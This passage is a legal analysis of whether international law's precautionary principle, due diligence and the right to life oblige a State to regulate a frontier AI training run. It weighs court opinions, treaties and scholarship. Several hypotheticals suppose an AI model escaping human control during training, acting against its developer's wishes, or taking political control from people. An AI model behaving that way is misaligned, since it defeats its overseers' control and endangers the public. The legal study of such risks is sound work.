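Frédéric Gilles Sourgens proposed in 2020 that lawyers speak of a "precaution presumption". In ordinary legal usage, a presumption is something a court assumes until someone proves otherwise. A presumption that a credible threat is real would help State A a great deal, because State B would have to rebut it, and State B has most of the information about the training run. But the closer a presumption comes to making State B prove that the run is safe, the more it resembles the reversal of the burden of proof that the Court refused in *Pulp Mills*.

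The most developed middle position is in *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution of the Institut de Droit International, a private body of leading international lawyers. The Institut adopted it in Rabat that August, about a month after the climate opinion. Jutta Brunnée, the Toronto scholar who had welcomed that opinion, was one of the two rapporteurs. The resolution covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace.

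Under Article 3(4) of the resolution, due diligence "encompasses the taking of appropriate precautionary measures" for activities that may entail a risk of serious or irreversible harm. A State that takes no such measures fails to exercise due diligence and so breaches the duty of prevention. The Institute does not list precaution as a separate duty.

The Institute also separated two thresholds that the Seabed Chamber had not clearly distinguished. Article 5 requires an assessment before a proposed activity starts if there are "plausible indications" that it may cause significant harm. Precautionary measures have a higher threshold, a possible risk of serious or irreversible harm. So a State may have to assess an activity's risks before it has to restrict the activity.

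Article 1(4) may interest State A even more because it defines risk to include "a low probability of disastrous impacts" as well as a high probability of significant ones. Under this definition, State B could not dismiss a danger just because it is improbable, although the article does not specify a minimum probability. Under Article 7, States owe these duties to the international community as a whole, and any State may take action "in conformity with international law" to secure compliance. That wording does not settle whether uninjured States may take countermeasures.

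State A should not overstate the authority of this text. The Institute's members are individual experts, so their resolution is not state practice. They said they were aiming at "clarification and progressive development" of the law, and progressive development means proposing what the law should become. The articles do not distinguish existing law from proposals. Article 3(4) is probably the safest part to cite because it follows the climate opinion closely.

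### Which arguments survive the climate opinion

McIntyre and Mosedale's claim that precaution had crystallised into customary law is the weakest. Twenty-eight years after they made it, the contents list in the version of the opinion that the United Nations circulated puts precaution under "Other principles", two headings after customary law. Sands and Peel's more cautious claim is still arguable, though the Court's silence counts against it.

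If the Court is right, Trouwborst was wrong to call precaution an independent customary rule, but much of what he thought it required applies as part of due diligence. He thought that a State must act on reasonable grounds for concern about serious or irreversible harm, even if it cannot tell how probable the harm is. The Court now expects something similar from a diligent State that faces plausible indications of risk. State A could therefore use his book to argue about what diligence requires without having to defend his claim that the rule is independent.

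The objection about inconsistent wording is now somewhat weaker for the same reason. If precaution is part of due diligence, a judge can apply the Court's test without reconciling the World Charter with the Cartagena Protocol. The objection still applies to an independent rule, because State A would have to prove that rule's content from those texts.

The American argument that a risk must be quantified is now hard to maintain, because a State with only "plausible indications" of a danger will rarely have numbers. The argument that treaty-based practice proves nothing about custom is sound in theory, but the judges might not insist on it, as they showed with impact assessment and the duty to co-operate.

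The denial of *opinio juris* remains a serious obstacle. No recent decision shows that the United States or Canada now accepts precaution as an independent customary duty. But that denial matters less if State A pleads the duty of prevention, since even the United States accepted that the Court had recognised that duty.

### Does precaution reach beyond the environment?

A separate dispute over what the rule covers may matter more for AI than the dispute over its status. Trouwborst reads the customary rule broadly in most respects. In his view, it applies within a State's own territory as well as across borders, to old activities as well as new ones, and to every kind of technology. It covers ignorance as well as measurable risk. But it applies only to environmental harm, and he takes the environment to mean air, soil, water, plants and animals and the processes that connect them. Human health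 counts if an environmental impact threatens it. He doubts that the customary rule covers health problems as such, such as those caused by unsafe food.

On this view, the rule could apply to an AI system, since no technology is exempt, but it would cover only some of the harm that State A fears. It would apply if an AI system caused a chemical plant to poison a river and the people who drink from it, but not if the system shut down hospitals and killed the same number of people.

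Sands and Peel see a wider role for precaution. Treaty law gives this view some support, since Article 5.7 of the WTO's health agreement deals with food safety and the Cartagena Protocol also takes account of risks to human health. But both are weak evidence of the customary duty that State A needs, because they are treaty provisions and mainly protect a government that chooses to restrict a product.

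The recent authorities mostly support the narrower view. The Court discussed precaution as part of environmental law, and the Institute of International Law defines the environment as the Earth's living and non-living natural elements. In the climate proceedings, the United States urged the Court not to recognise a general duty of due diligence outside the environmental field. To extend a customary rule to AI, State A would need practice and *opinio juris* on AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues instead that precaution is a general principle of international law that has expanded to cover any existential risk to humanity.

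## Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025: the argument that States must already regulate AI

Three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong think that a State which leaves advanced AI unregulated is already breaking the law. In the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, Druzin and colleagues argue that every State must act to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though nobody can say how large that risk is. They do not claim that extinction is likely. They claim that experts cannot rule it out and that nobody could undo it afterwards, so States may not wait for proof. Their argument has five steps:

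1. Precaution is a general principle of international law.
2. It covers threats to human life and health, including threats from new technologies, and not only threats to the environment.
3. So many AI experts are alarmed that AI meets the threshold of "serious or irreversible damage".
4. Precaution requires States to act on such a threat and does not merely permit them to.
5. The right to life turns this requirement into a positive duty to regulate AI, including the private companies that develop it.

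Druzin, Boute and Ramsden wrote before the International Court of Justice gave its climate opinion in July 2025. The opinion undermines the first step of their argument and gives little support to the second. It supports the third somewhat and the fourth a good deal, and it suggests a better version of the fifth.

### Does "general principle" avoid the problem of proving custom?

Relying on a general principle would spare State A from proving *opinio juris*, but State A would still have to show that the community of nations recognises the principle. Druzin and colleagues mention that many national legal systems adopted precaution first, citing the United States and the European Union as examples, but they do not compare the laws. Their main evidence is a list of environmental treaties and a reference to "broad state practice". To show that precaution is a general principle, they cite the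 Seabed Chamber on the trend towards custom, and Sands and Peel and McIntyre and Mosedale on custom. They also cite the *EC–Biotech* panel, which had found no authoritative decision recognising precaution as either custom or a general principle.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden use the same evidence for a general principle as they did for custom, so State B can repeat every objection it had to custom. They also move from "general principles of international environmental law", the subject of their sources, to a general principle of international law as a whole.

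The Court classed precaution as a guiding principle, which makes this step harder to defend. But State A may not need it. Under paragraph 161 of the climate opinion, precaution guides the interpretation of "the most directly relevant legal rules", and paragraph 145 includes human rights treaties and customary human rights among those rules. State A could therefore base the obligation on the right to life and use precaution only to interpret it. State B would reply that the Court was describing the law relevant to climate change. This argument is still stronger than the article's, because it does not depend on precaution creating an obligation.

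### Precaution outside the environment

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's first argument for extending precaution is that governments and courts already use it to protect health. They cite the WTO's health agreement, treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and *Artegodan*, an EU case about medicines. The court in *Artegodan* held that precaution applies to health and consumer safety, even though the EU treaty mentions it only for the environment. This is the clearest of their examples, but it interprets EU law, which binds only the EU and its members.

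Their second argument is based on the purpose of environmental principles. The Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development", and the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 refers to both the natural and the man-made environment. Druzin and colleagues infer that principles developed to protect people from environmental damage now apply to damage from AI.

This argument seems too broad. Most law exists to protect people in some way, so that purpose alone does not extend a rule about poisoned rivers to everything that can kill. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden do cite contrary authorities in a footnote, including Trouwborst's view that the customary precautionary principle applies only to the environment. The Court's opinion gives them little support here, since its paragraphs on precaution and due diligence concern the duty to prevent environmental harm.

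### Is expert alarm evidence of a threat?

Druzin and colleagues distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks that they accept as possible but cannot quantify, and risks whose existence they dispute. They put human extinction by AI among the disputed risks. State B could use this concession to argue that Principle 15 does not cover extinction by AI, because the principle applies where there "are" threats.

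Druzin, Boute and Ramsden rely largely on expert opinion to show that the threat is serious. In a 2022 survey, more than a third of researchers in natural language processing thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that "these respondents" put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher, but the footnote also cites a second survey, so it is unclear whether the same people gave both answers. Much of the rest of their case is theoretical, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, people included, into paper clips.

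A survey shows that experts are worried, but a court would want to know what they are worried about and why. The WTO's judges accepted minority scientific opinion in *EC–Hormones*, but they looked for scientists who had investigated the particular issue. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden would do better to base this step on the evidence behind the experts' concern than on a survey showing that concern.

The climate opinion helps Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's argument in one way, because Foster reads the Court as "unequivocal" that precaution applies where the science is uncertain, and the test of plausible indications does not require a scientific consensus. But the Court also said that the existence of a risk "should be determined objectively", and that standard applies to people who are alarmed about AI as well as to those who are complacent about it.

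Druzin, Boute and Ramsden compare AI with climate change in 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators of a new treaty that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," he said. He was right about the danger of waiting, but he was asking governments to accept an obligation, whereas the article needs to show that they already have one.

### From permission to duty

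Druzin and colleagues concede that the exact meaning of precaution, and so the obligations it imposes, "remains unclear". They base their argument for a duty to regulate AI on the word "shall" in Principle 15, the Seabed Chamber's opinion and Judge Cançado Trindade's view that precaution is "potentially" an obligation to act. They also cite EU cases such as *Pillbox 38*, a 2016 ruling on electronic cigarettes that required action once there was serious scientific information about potential risks to health. They treat the version of precaution that only permits States to act as a weaker alternative, useful mainly for defending restrictions on AI against trade complaints.

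When Druzin, Boute and Ramsden wrote, their best authority for this step concerned seabed mining. The Court has since applied the same test to every State as part of due diligence, which makes the step much stronger, but only for environmental harm.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden also concede that reversing the burden of proof "has not yet received sufficient international support", but they call it "logical" to put the burden on AI developers. They say that no AI product should reach the market until its potential adverse effects, including any existential threat, "are fully understood". Nobody fully understands the effects of a new general-purpose technology, so this requirement could easily become a permanent ban.

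A rule about market approval would also apply too late to prevent the danger that most worries Druzin, Boute and Ramsden. If a model could escape human control during training or testing, the harm might occur before the company sought approval to sell it. State A does not need this part of the argument, and *Pulp Mills* is directly against it.

### Why the right to life is useful to State A

The right to life appears in Article 6 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in regional human rights conventions. It is also part of customary international law, which matters for China because it has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. The United States is a party to the Covenant.

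The right to life forbids a State to kill people arbitrarily, but that prohibition does not bind private AI companies. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden accept this, and also that the United Nations principles on business and human rights create no legal obligation for companies. They rely instead on the State's positive duty to protect people from harm by others.

The main source on that duty is the Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019). The committee is the expert body that monitors the Covenant, and its general comments are influential but not binding. In paragraph 18, the committee says States must adopt laws or other measures to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private entities. Under paragraph 7, a State may violate the right to life even if nobody dies.

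These two paragraphs do not limit the duty to the environment. If the right to life covers a threat, it does not matter whether the threat comes through a poisoned river or a hospital shutdown. This avoids the problem with the second step and is probably the best reason to take the article seriously.

The European Court of Human Rights has also said that a State must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and require those in charge to take practical measures to protect people. Druzin and colleagues would apply the same duty to AI, though they leave the form of regulation to others. State B might satisfy the duty by licensing and inspecting the training run, without stopping it.

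### How certain must a threat to life be?

In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of "a real and immediate risk" to the life of identified people. A risk of AI catastrophe whose probability is unknown would likely fail that test. A year earlier, in *Balmer-Schafroth*, the same court had ruled against Swiss residents who objected to a nuclear power station's licence, because they had not shown a specific and imminent danger. Seven judges dissented, and Judge Pettiti wrote that they would have preferred a judgment reinforcing the precautionary principle.

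Druzin, Boute and Ramsden answer that *Osman* is about protecting particular people from particular attackers, and that a broader test should apply to dangers facing a whole society. Several later sources support their argument, but each has a limit that matters for AI.

#### General comment 36

The Human Rights Committee uses the test of reasonable foreseeability and does not require an imminent threat. It mentions the precautionary approach only in paragraph 62, on environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development, where it says States should "pay due regard" to that approach.

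The Human Rights Committee deliberately put precaution in the paragraph on the environment rather than in the general paragraphs on the duty to protect life. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Adopts Two Additional Paragraphs* (2018), the committee's rapporteur, Yuval Shany, presented it as an addition to the draft paragraph on the environment. The International Court of Justice later quoted paragraph 62 at length in the climate opinion, but stopped before the sentence that mentions precaution.

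Druzin and colleagues extend precaution to every grave threat by relying on the principle that courts should interpret rights so that they are effective. They quote Shany's remark that acting only at the last minute would be like "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". This is a good argument for early prevention, but it does not show how much evidence a State needs before it must act.

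Under paragraph 21 of the general comment, States also need only take reasonable measures that do not impose "disproportionate burdens" on them. State B would certainly argue that halting its leading AI company was disproportionate.

Paragraph 65 is more promising for State A. In it, the committee says that nobody should develop and put into operation autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless it has been established that their use would comply with the right to life. This comes close to reversing the burden of proof for a kind of AI. But it is about weapons, and the committee expressed it as a view about what should happen.

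Druzin, Boute and Ramsden cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) to show that a threat need not be imminent, because the committee considered sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead. The case gives them only limited support, because the committee found that Australia had violated the Torres Strait Islanders' rights to home and culture, but not their right to life. One reason was that ten to fifteen years left the government time to act. State B could argue that it also has time to act on any AI catastrophe that is still some years away.

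#### Tătar and the Naples waste case

*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) concerned a gold mine at Baia Mare that used cyanide. A dam there had broken, and Hungary estimated that the leak killed 1,000 tonnes of fish, according to the Council of Europe's *Tătar v. Romania*. Romania let the company continue operating. The European Court of Human Rights held that the State had failed to assess the risks properly and to protect the people living nearby. The ECHR Blog's *Environmental Pollution Judgment* (2009) noted that the court referred to precaution twice but decided the case under the right to private life and home rather than the right to life.

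*Tătar* therefore supports a duty to investigate a danger and inform the public about it. It is less relevant to a danger that has never materialised, because the accident had already shown what the mine could do. The same is true of other cases in the article. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden describe a rubbish tip in Turkey and a reservoir in Russia as threats that had "yet to materialize", but the court decided those cases after a fatal explosion and a flood.

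A stronger authority is *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), on decades of illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples. This time the European Court of Human Rights did apply the right to life. Italy argued that studies of disease in the area could not prove what had made any particular person ill. As the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) explained, the court thought it enough that the studies showed a serious risk to the exposed population. It held that doubt about the precise effects on an individual did not remove the State's duty to protect. Strasbourg Observers (2025) described this as an application of the precautionary principle and found it notable that the case involved purely private activities.

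The judgment would help State A because the court accepted statistical danger to a population as a threat to life. But the court still required a risk that was "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable". According to the ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025), the court considered the risk imminent because the applicants had lived for a long time in places that the State had identified as polluted. The uncertainty was about who would fall ill and how. The uncertainty about AI is harder because scientists disagree about whether the danger exists at all.

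#### The Inter-American opinions

The article's most direct support comes from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' 2017 opinion on the environment, OC-23/17. The Court said that States must act in keeping with the precautionary principle to protect the right to life, even without scientific certainty. But it was referring to possible "serious and irreversible damage to the environment", so the problem with the second step applies here too.

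The same court went further in OC-32/25, an opinion on the climate emergency that Chile and Colombia had requested. The opinion is dated 29 May 2025 (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, *Official Summary Issued by the Inter-American Court*, 2025), and the article does not discuss it. Observatoire Nature's *Analytical Summary of Advisory Opinion OC-32/25* (2025) describes the duties in the opinion as based partly on precaution. According to ASIL (2025), these include a duty to supervise and regulate private activities that may violate rights.

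Two other parts of the opinion seem especially useful to State A. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), the court called the climate emergency an existential threat to the future of humankind. It also declared that causing massive and irreversible harm to the environment violates *jus cogens*, the small set of rules that no State may set aside, even by treaty. This shows that judges are willing to treat a threat to humanity's survival as a human rights issue.

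However, it is risky to rely heavily on the *jus cogens* finding. A Verfassungsblog commentary called it the opinion's "most legally audacious" contribution, and ICONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* notes that the judges were not unanimous on the most ambitious points. The rule protects the vital balance of ecosystems, so it might not cover an AI catastrophe that killed people but left ecosystems intact. The court was also dealing with a danger that is already well established.

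### Would State B owe the duty to people in State A?

Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a State's own territory or control. Druzin and colleagues cite OC-23/17 to argue that States' duties under these treaties also cover threats that cross borders. The Human Rights Committee likewise extends these duties to activities, including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on life abroad.

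The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted jurisdiction more narrowly. In April 2024 it refused to consider complaints by young people in Portugal against 32 other States over their emissions, because the applicants were outside those States' jurisdiction. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice found it unnecessary to decide when a State exercises jurisdiction abroad.

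The problem is smaller for a global catastrophe. If a model trained in State B could kill people everywhere, it could kill State B's own population, whom State B clearly must protect. State A could complain as another party to the Covenant with an interest in seeing it observed. That would give State A a stronger argument that State B had breached the Covenant, but would not settle whether State A may take countermeasures on behalf of State B's citizens.

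### Has any State accepted a duty of precaution for AI?

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. They agreed that the risks are "best addressed through international cooperation", but did not say that any State owes precautions to another.

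State A could instead use the declaration as evidence of foreseeability. A government that has acknowledged in writing that AI could cause catastrophic harm will find it awkward to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it. The British deputy prime minister told the General Assembly in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That is also a policy statement, but State A could use it in the same way.

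The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is a treaty, and Article 16(4) uses the word "shall". Each party must assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI. This is weaker than it first appears:

- The party must assess whether a ban is needed, and does not have to impose one.
- The duty arises only for uses that the party itself "considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
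- The convention generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with those values. Much of a frontier training run might fall within that exclusion.

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling on States to refrain from using AI systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights, but the resolution is a recommendation and covers only non-military AI. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel to inform policy without prescribing it, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which it planned to hold for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. A government can take part in such a dialogue without believing that the law requires it to regulate AI.

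The European Union has the most relevant legislation. Its AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems. Druzin and colleagues say that it does not directly confront the risk of extinction, although its preamble mentions problems of control over general-purpose models. In 2017, the European Parliament called for safety evaluations of AI and robotics "in compliance with the precautionary principle". This parliamentary resolution is probably the article's clearest link between precaution and AI, but it concerns European policy, and a legislature can protect its own public without thinking that it owes State A the same protection.

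American policy is evidence against such a duty. The Trump administration revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and set out to remove barriers to American AI leadership. In September 2025 a US representative told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A State can oppose a global regulator and still accept some legal duties, but the United States, which hosts several leading AI companies, is hardly showing *opinio juris* for a duty to restrain them.

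No State appears to have claimed that precaution already obliges it, or any other State, to regulate AI. The article cites no such claim, and later writing does not suggest that any State has since made one. In April 2026, Sayapin's *International Law for a Fragile World* proposed a continuous duty to anticipate risks from AI, but as one that States "should be required" to accept. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* maintains that international law already applies to AI and that due diligence "may inform" what States must do, but it does not mention precaution. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) still described diplomacy on the subject as slow and fragmented.

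This silence seriously weakens the claim that an independent principle of precaution now covers AI, but it does less damage to the argument from the right to life. Courts applied that existing right to a new danger when they held that Russia had to protect people from mudslides, without first looking for a special customary rule on mudslides. State A would say that AI is another such danger. State B could accept that and still object to relaxing the required level of evidence, because the sources that relax it mostly concern the environment.

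### The cost of being careful

Druzin and colleagues also answer critics who think precaution would do more harm than good. John McGinnis, an American law professor, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present. He argues that the benefits are certain, while experts disagree about whether the risk exists, so regulators should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, writing for a technology policy think tank, warn that precaution based on "exaggerated fears" would slow innovation and economic growth.

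*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American think tank AEI, makes the narrower objection that risk rules designed for older AI do not suit large language models, and it prefers rules for specific applications. That might work for a medical chatbot, but State A is worried about training, and a model still in training has no specific application.

Principle 15 is an answer to McGinnis's advice to wait for more knowledge, but not to his point about benefits, because it still lets governments reject measures that cost too much.

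The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known version of the objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Slowing AI might delay a life-saving drug and not slowing it might lead to a catastrophe, so a government that must avoid every uncertain danger can do neither.

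Druzin, Boute and Ramsden reply that Sunstein himself made an exception for catastrophes. He accepted that precaution has "a legitimate place" where people face a potentially catastrophic risk to which nobody can assign a probability. For such cases he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators may allow a large margin of safety and need less evidence that the harm is probable. Regulators should still choose the least costly way of achieving their aim.

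Druzin, Boute and Ramsden therefore separate cost-effectiveness from cost-benefit analysis. Suppose two security measures would make it equally hard to steal a dangerous model, and one costs half as much. Under a cost-effectiveness test, the government should require the cheaper one. Under cost-benefit analysis, it must decide whether preventing the theft is worth the money at all, which is difficult without a probability.

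This is a good reply to critics who cite Sunstein as if he opposed all precaution. It is less useful as a legal argument, because Sunstein was advising regulators on sensible policy, not describing what States have agreed to. His exception also works best when only one of the options could end in catastrophe. State B might argue that if it stopped, a less careful State C would build the same model first. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden partly concede this when they describe AI developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody can safely slow down alone. If both stopping and continuing could end in catastrophe, the principle gives no basis for choosing between them.

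The objection can also be based on human rights. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden acknowledge that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, encourages States to use AI to protect the right to life, for instance against outbreaks of disease. State B could therefore invoke the same right to justify continuing. That argument is strongest against a complete halt and much weaker against a duty to assess the model's dangers, keep the ability to shut it down and discuss the risks with other governments, since none of these would deprive State B of most of the benefits it wants.

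## Which existing duty could cover an AI catastrophe

If precaution only guides how other duties apply, State A has to find a duty that covers the harm it fears. Besides the right to life, the three main candidates are the customary duty to prevent environmental harm, a wider version of that duty in articles the International Law Commission adopted in 2001, and a duty from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. The *Corfu Channel* duty forbids a State to knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other States. Nobody designed these duties for AI, and each lacks something State A needs.

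### Which catastrophes would harm the environment?

The International Court of Justice tied precaution to the duty to prevent significant environmental harm, so State A would be safest relying on that duty. Whether it can depends on how the catastrophe would happen.

An existing duty easily covers some scenarios, such as an AI system that poisons rivers through the chemical plants it controls, or one that pursues its own goals by covering farmland with factories until people can no longer live there.

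An engineered pathogen is harder to classify. A disease that spreads through wild birds or destroys wheat harms the environment, but one that infects only people might leave ecosystems intact. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, counts damage to human health and property in other States as relevant harm, alongside damage to the environment and agriculture. On that view, State A could rely on the deaths themselves. State B would prefer Trouwborst's view of the customary precautionary rule, on which human health counts only if an environmental impact threatens it.

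Other catastrophes fall outside the duty because they would not damage the natural environment. For example, AI systems might cause a financial collapse, or people could permanently lose political control to AI.

State A might argue that the training run affects the environment anyway, because the data centre uses a great deal of electricity. Even if that argument succeeded, it would only oblige State B to deal with the emissions, which State B could do by switching to wind power without changing the model.

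State A would do better to base its claim on one environmental catastrophe that the model could plausibly cause. The duty does not have to cover everything State A fears, because many of the precautions against one catastrophe also guard against others. If State B must protect the model from theft, keep the ability to shut it down and test whether it could help someone release a crop disease, those measures also reduce the risk of a political takeover. But State A would then need evidence about crop disease in particular.

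### The 2001 articles: unlikely disasters, but physical ones

The commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm are not a treaty, though international courts have relied on them. They cover more than environmental harm. Under the commission's commentary, quoted in *‘Handle with Care’* (Coco and Dias, 2024), harm must have a "real detrimental effect" on matters such as human health, industry, property, the environment or agriculture in other States. The harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The articles also apply to lawful activities, so State A would not have to show that training a model is unlawful in itself.

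The main obstacle is Article 1, which limits the articles to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The commentary refers to physical uses of territory with "adverse physical transboundary effects". The mill on the border river meets this test because its bleach flows downstream.

A training run is also a physical use of territory, since it needs buildings, chips and electricity. Deaths in State A would be physical effects, while lost savings or a manipulated election would not. The connection between the training run and the deaths is harder to classify as physical, because what crosses the border is likely to be software or information. Suppose a group in State C uses State B's model to design a pathogen, which then reaches State A. State B would argue that the physical consequences of its training run are heat and emissions, and that the group caused the epidemic.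 State A would answer that the articles are meant to prevent physical harm to people, however many steps separate the training run from the harm. State A's case would be stronger if the model itself shut down its water pumps, because no other person's decision would come between the model's action and the harm.

Coco and Dias think the customary principle is wider than the articles based on it. In their view, the commission limited the text to physical uses of territory for practical reasons, and the principle grew out of disputes about weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. They also cite practice on non-physical losses, such as anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. They conclude that a State might breach the principle by allowing AI-enabled disinformation campaigns against another State's population.

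The evidence for this is rather weak. Relocation costs and anxiety about nuclear damage both result from a physical danger, so they do little to show that the principle covers harm with no physical element. Coco and Dias also quote the commission's special rapporteur, who wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to confine the topic to "questions of an ecological nature" or to any other subcategory of "activities involving the physical uses of territory". This supports applying the principle to hospitals as well as rivers, but the wording seems to assume a physical activity.

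A 1936 convention on broadcasting is a better example. Its parties must ensure that transmissions from their territory do not incite war, which shows that governments can accept duties about harm caused by radio broadcasts. State B would reply that the convention binds only its parties, and that governments may have needed a treaty because custom did not cover the subject.

Article 2 is much more helpful to State A. Like the Institute of International Law's 2025 resolution, it defines risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, so even an unlikely AI catastrophe could count.

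Under the commentary, a State must also "keep abreast of technological changes and scientific developments", and new scientific knowledge may reveal a risk nobody had noticed. If State B approved a training run when the danger seemed far-fetched, it might still have to reconsider after worrying test results. But Article 2 only defines which risks count and does not remove the requirement in Article 1, so an unlikely financial collapse remains outside the articles however disastrous it would be.

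### Corfu Channel: what must State B know?

Britain brought the *Corfu Channel* case after mines in Albanian waters damaged two of its warships. The Court held in 1949 that a State breaks the law if it knowingly lets others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". This duty is part of custom, and it applies even without environmental damage or physical consequences.

This duty could therefore cover some of the harm that the duty of prevention misses. If somebody in State B used an AI system to manipulate State A's elections, State A could rely on its right to freedom from outside intervention. Coco and Dias cite disinformation spread through recommendation algorithms as conduct that may violate this right.

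But the 1949 formula mentions only rights, so State A has to name one, and it is not clear that any State has a right to be spared a financial crash. Ridings (2024), the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on due diligence, uses a broader formula in *La diligence due en droit international*, referring to activities that harm the "rights and interests" of other States. A stable economy is certainly an interest. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025) lists which rights trigger the duty as a question that remains open.

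The word "knowingly" poses a bigger problem. As UNIDIR notes, the Court did not infer that a State knew of a danger merely because the danger was on its territory. The State must also have had a real chance to prevent or reduce the harm by reasonable action. The Court later reasoned similarly about attacks on diplomats in Tehran, holding Iran responsible because it knew of the danger and was able to act.

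Coco and Dias argue that a State breaches the duty if it should have known about the harm, even if it did not. Researchers have documented that AI often fails in situations it was not trained for, so Coco and Dias think a State that allows its use in such situations can be treated as knowing about the resulting harm. Their example is a government that lets companies use facial recognition abroad on ethnic groups the software was not trained to recognise.

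That example is much easier than an AI catastrophe, because the failure is familiar and the use is already under way. State B knows about the training run, but the run does not itself violate State A's rights. The Corfu Channel mines were already in the water in 1946, whereas State B would have to know about a later, perhaps unplanned, act by the company, a user or the system.

If the system acted against its developer's wishes, State B might argue that nobody had used its territory. State A would reply that the company had used the territory to run the system and had lost control of it. No court seems to have considered the point.

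Another problem is that the duty concerns territory. If someone copied the model to servers in State C, the harmful acts would come from there. Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, warned in a speech, *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, that a strictly territorial view may not suit cyberspace and other dangers without a clear location. He also said that technological capability raises the standard of what a State ought to know. State B would therefore find it harder to plead ignorance, because it has technical agencies.

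### The same duty in cyberspace

An AI system would do much of its harm through computer networks, and governments have already argued about whether the *Corfu Channel* duty binds them online.

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a voluntary norm that States should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. In 2021 they explained that a State has the necessary knowledge if it is "aware or has been notified in good faith" that such an act is taking place. It should then take appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps, but it does not have to monitor all activity on its networks.

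Coco and Dias write that Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence online as an obligation as well as a principle. Other governments have not gone so far, and UNIDIR lists the legal status of due diligence among the questions still in dispute. Digital Watch reported that the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed with a draft text from United Nations cyber talks, partly because it did not adequately reflect the discussions on due diligence.

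State B could cite this disagreement to deny that the duty applies to an AI model, but it would have to explain why computers are an exception to the general 1949 duty. The details of the 2021 text help State B more, because they concern wrongful acts already in progress and so do not cover a training run that has hurt nobody.

The provision on notice could still help after the model is in use. If State A found that a group in State B was using the model to attack hospitals, State A could send State B the evidence, and State B could no longer say that it did not know.

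### Can State B breach the duty before anything happens?

State A needs a duty that State B can breach before a catastrophe happens, and the three candidates differ on this too.

| Duty | Harm it covers | Can a State breach it before the harm occurs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention, as the Court described it in 2025 | Significant environmental harm | Yes |
| Prevention under the 2001 articles | Significant harm to people, property or the environment, through physical consequences | Disputed |
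| *Corfu Channel* | Acts contrary to another State's rights | Probably not |

Coco and Dias, who wrote their chapter in July 2021, think that a State breaches the *Corfu Channel* duty only once an act contrary to another State's rights occurs. They rely partly on the Court's 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, under which a State breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. They think a State breaches the no-harm principle behind the 2001 articles only once harm has occurred and the State has also failed to compensate the victim.

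For environmental harm, that view is hard to reconcile with the climate opinion. Shortly before the opinion, Sulyok had also argued that a State can breach the duty of prevention by creating a foreseeable risk, but she acknowledged that no court had yet found such a breach where no harm had occurred.

The *Corfu Channel* duty covers the widest range of harm, but it may give State A no claim until it is too late. The duty that State B can most clearly breach before harm occurs covers only the environment. State A therefore has another reason to base its claim on an environmental catastrophe, even if it worries more about losing political control.

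Coco and Dias also discuss a narrower duty, which has a similar limit. Every State must ensure respect for the laws of war, and in their view this applies in peacetime to States that develop or sell AI that others may use in armed conflict. State A could invoke this duty if State B's model were likely to select targets for weapons. But Coco and Dias think a State breaches the duty only after the harm occurs, and the duty does not cover a catastrophe unconnected with war.

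### Is due diligence a duty of its own?

State A would not have to choose between these duties if due diligence were itself a general duty not to let activities on one's territory harm other States. The International Law Commission took up this question in May 2025 and appointed Ridings to lead the work.

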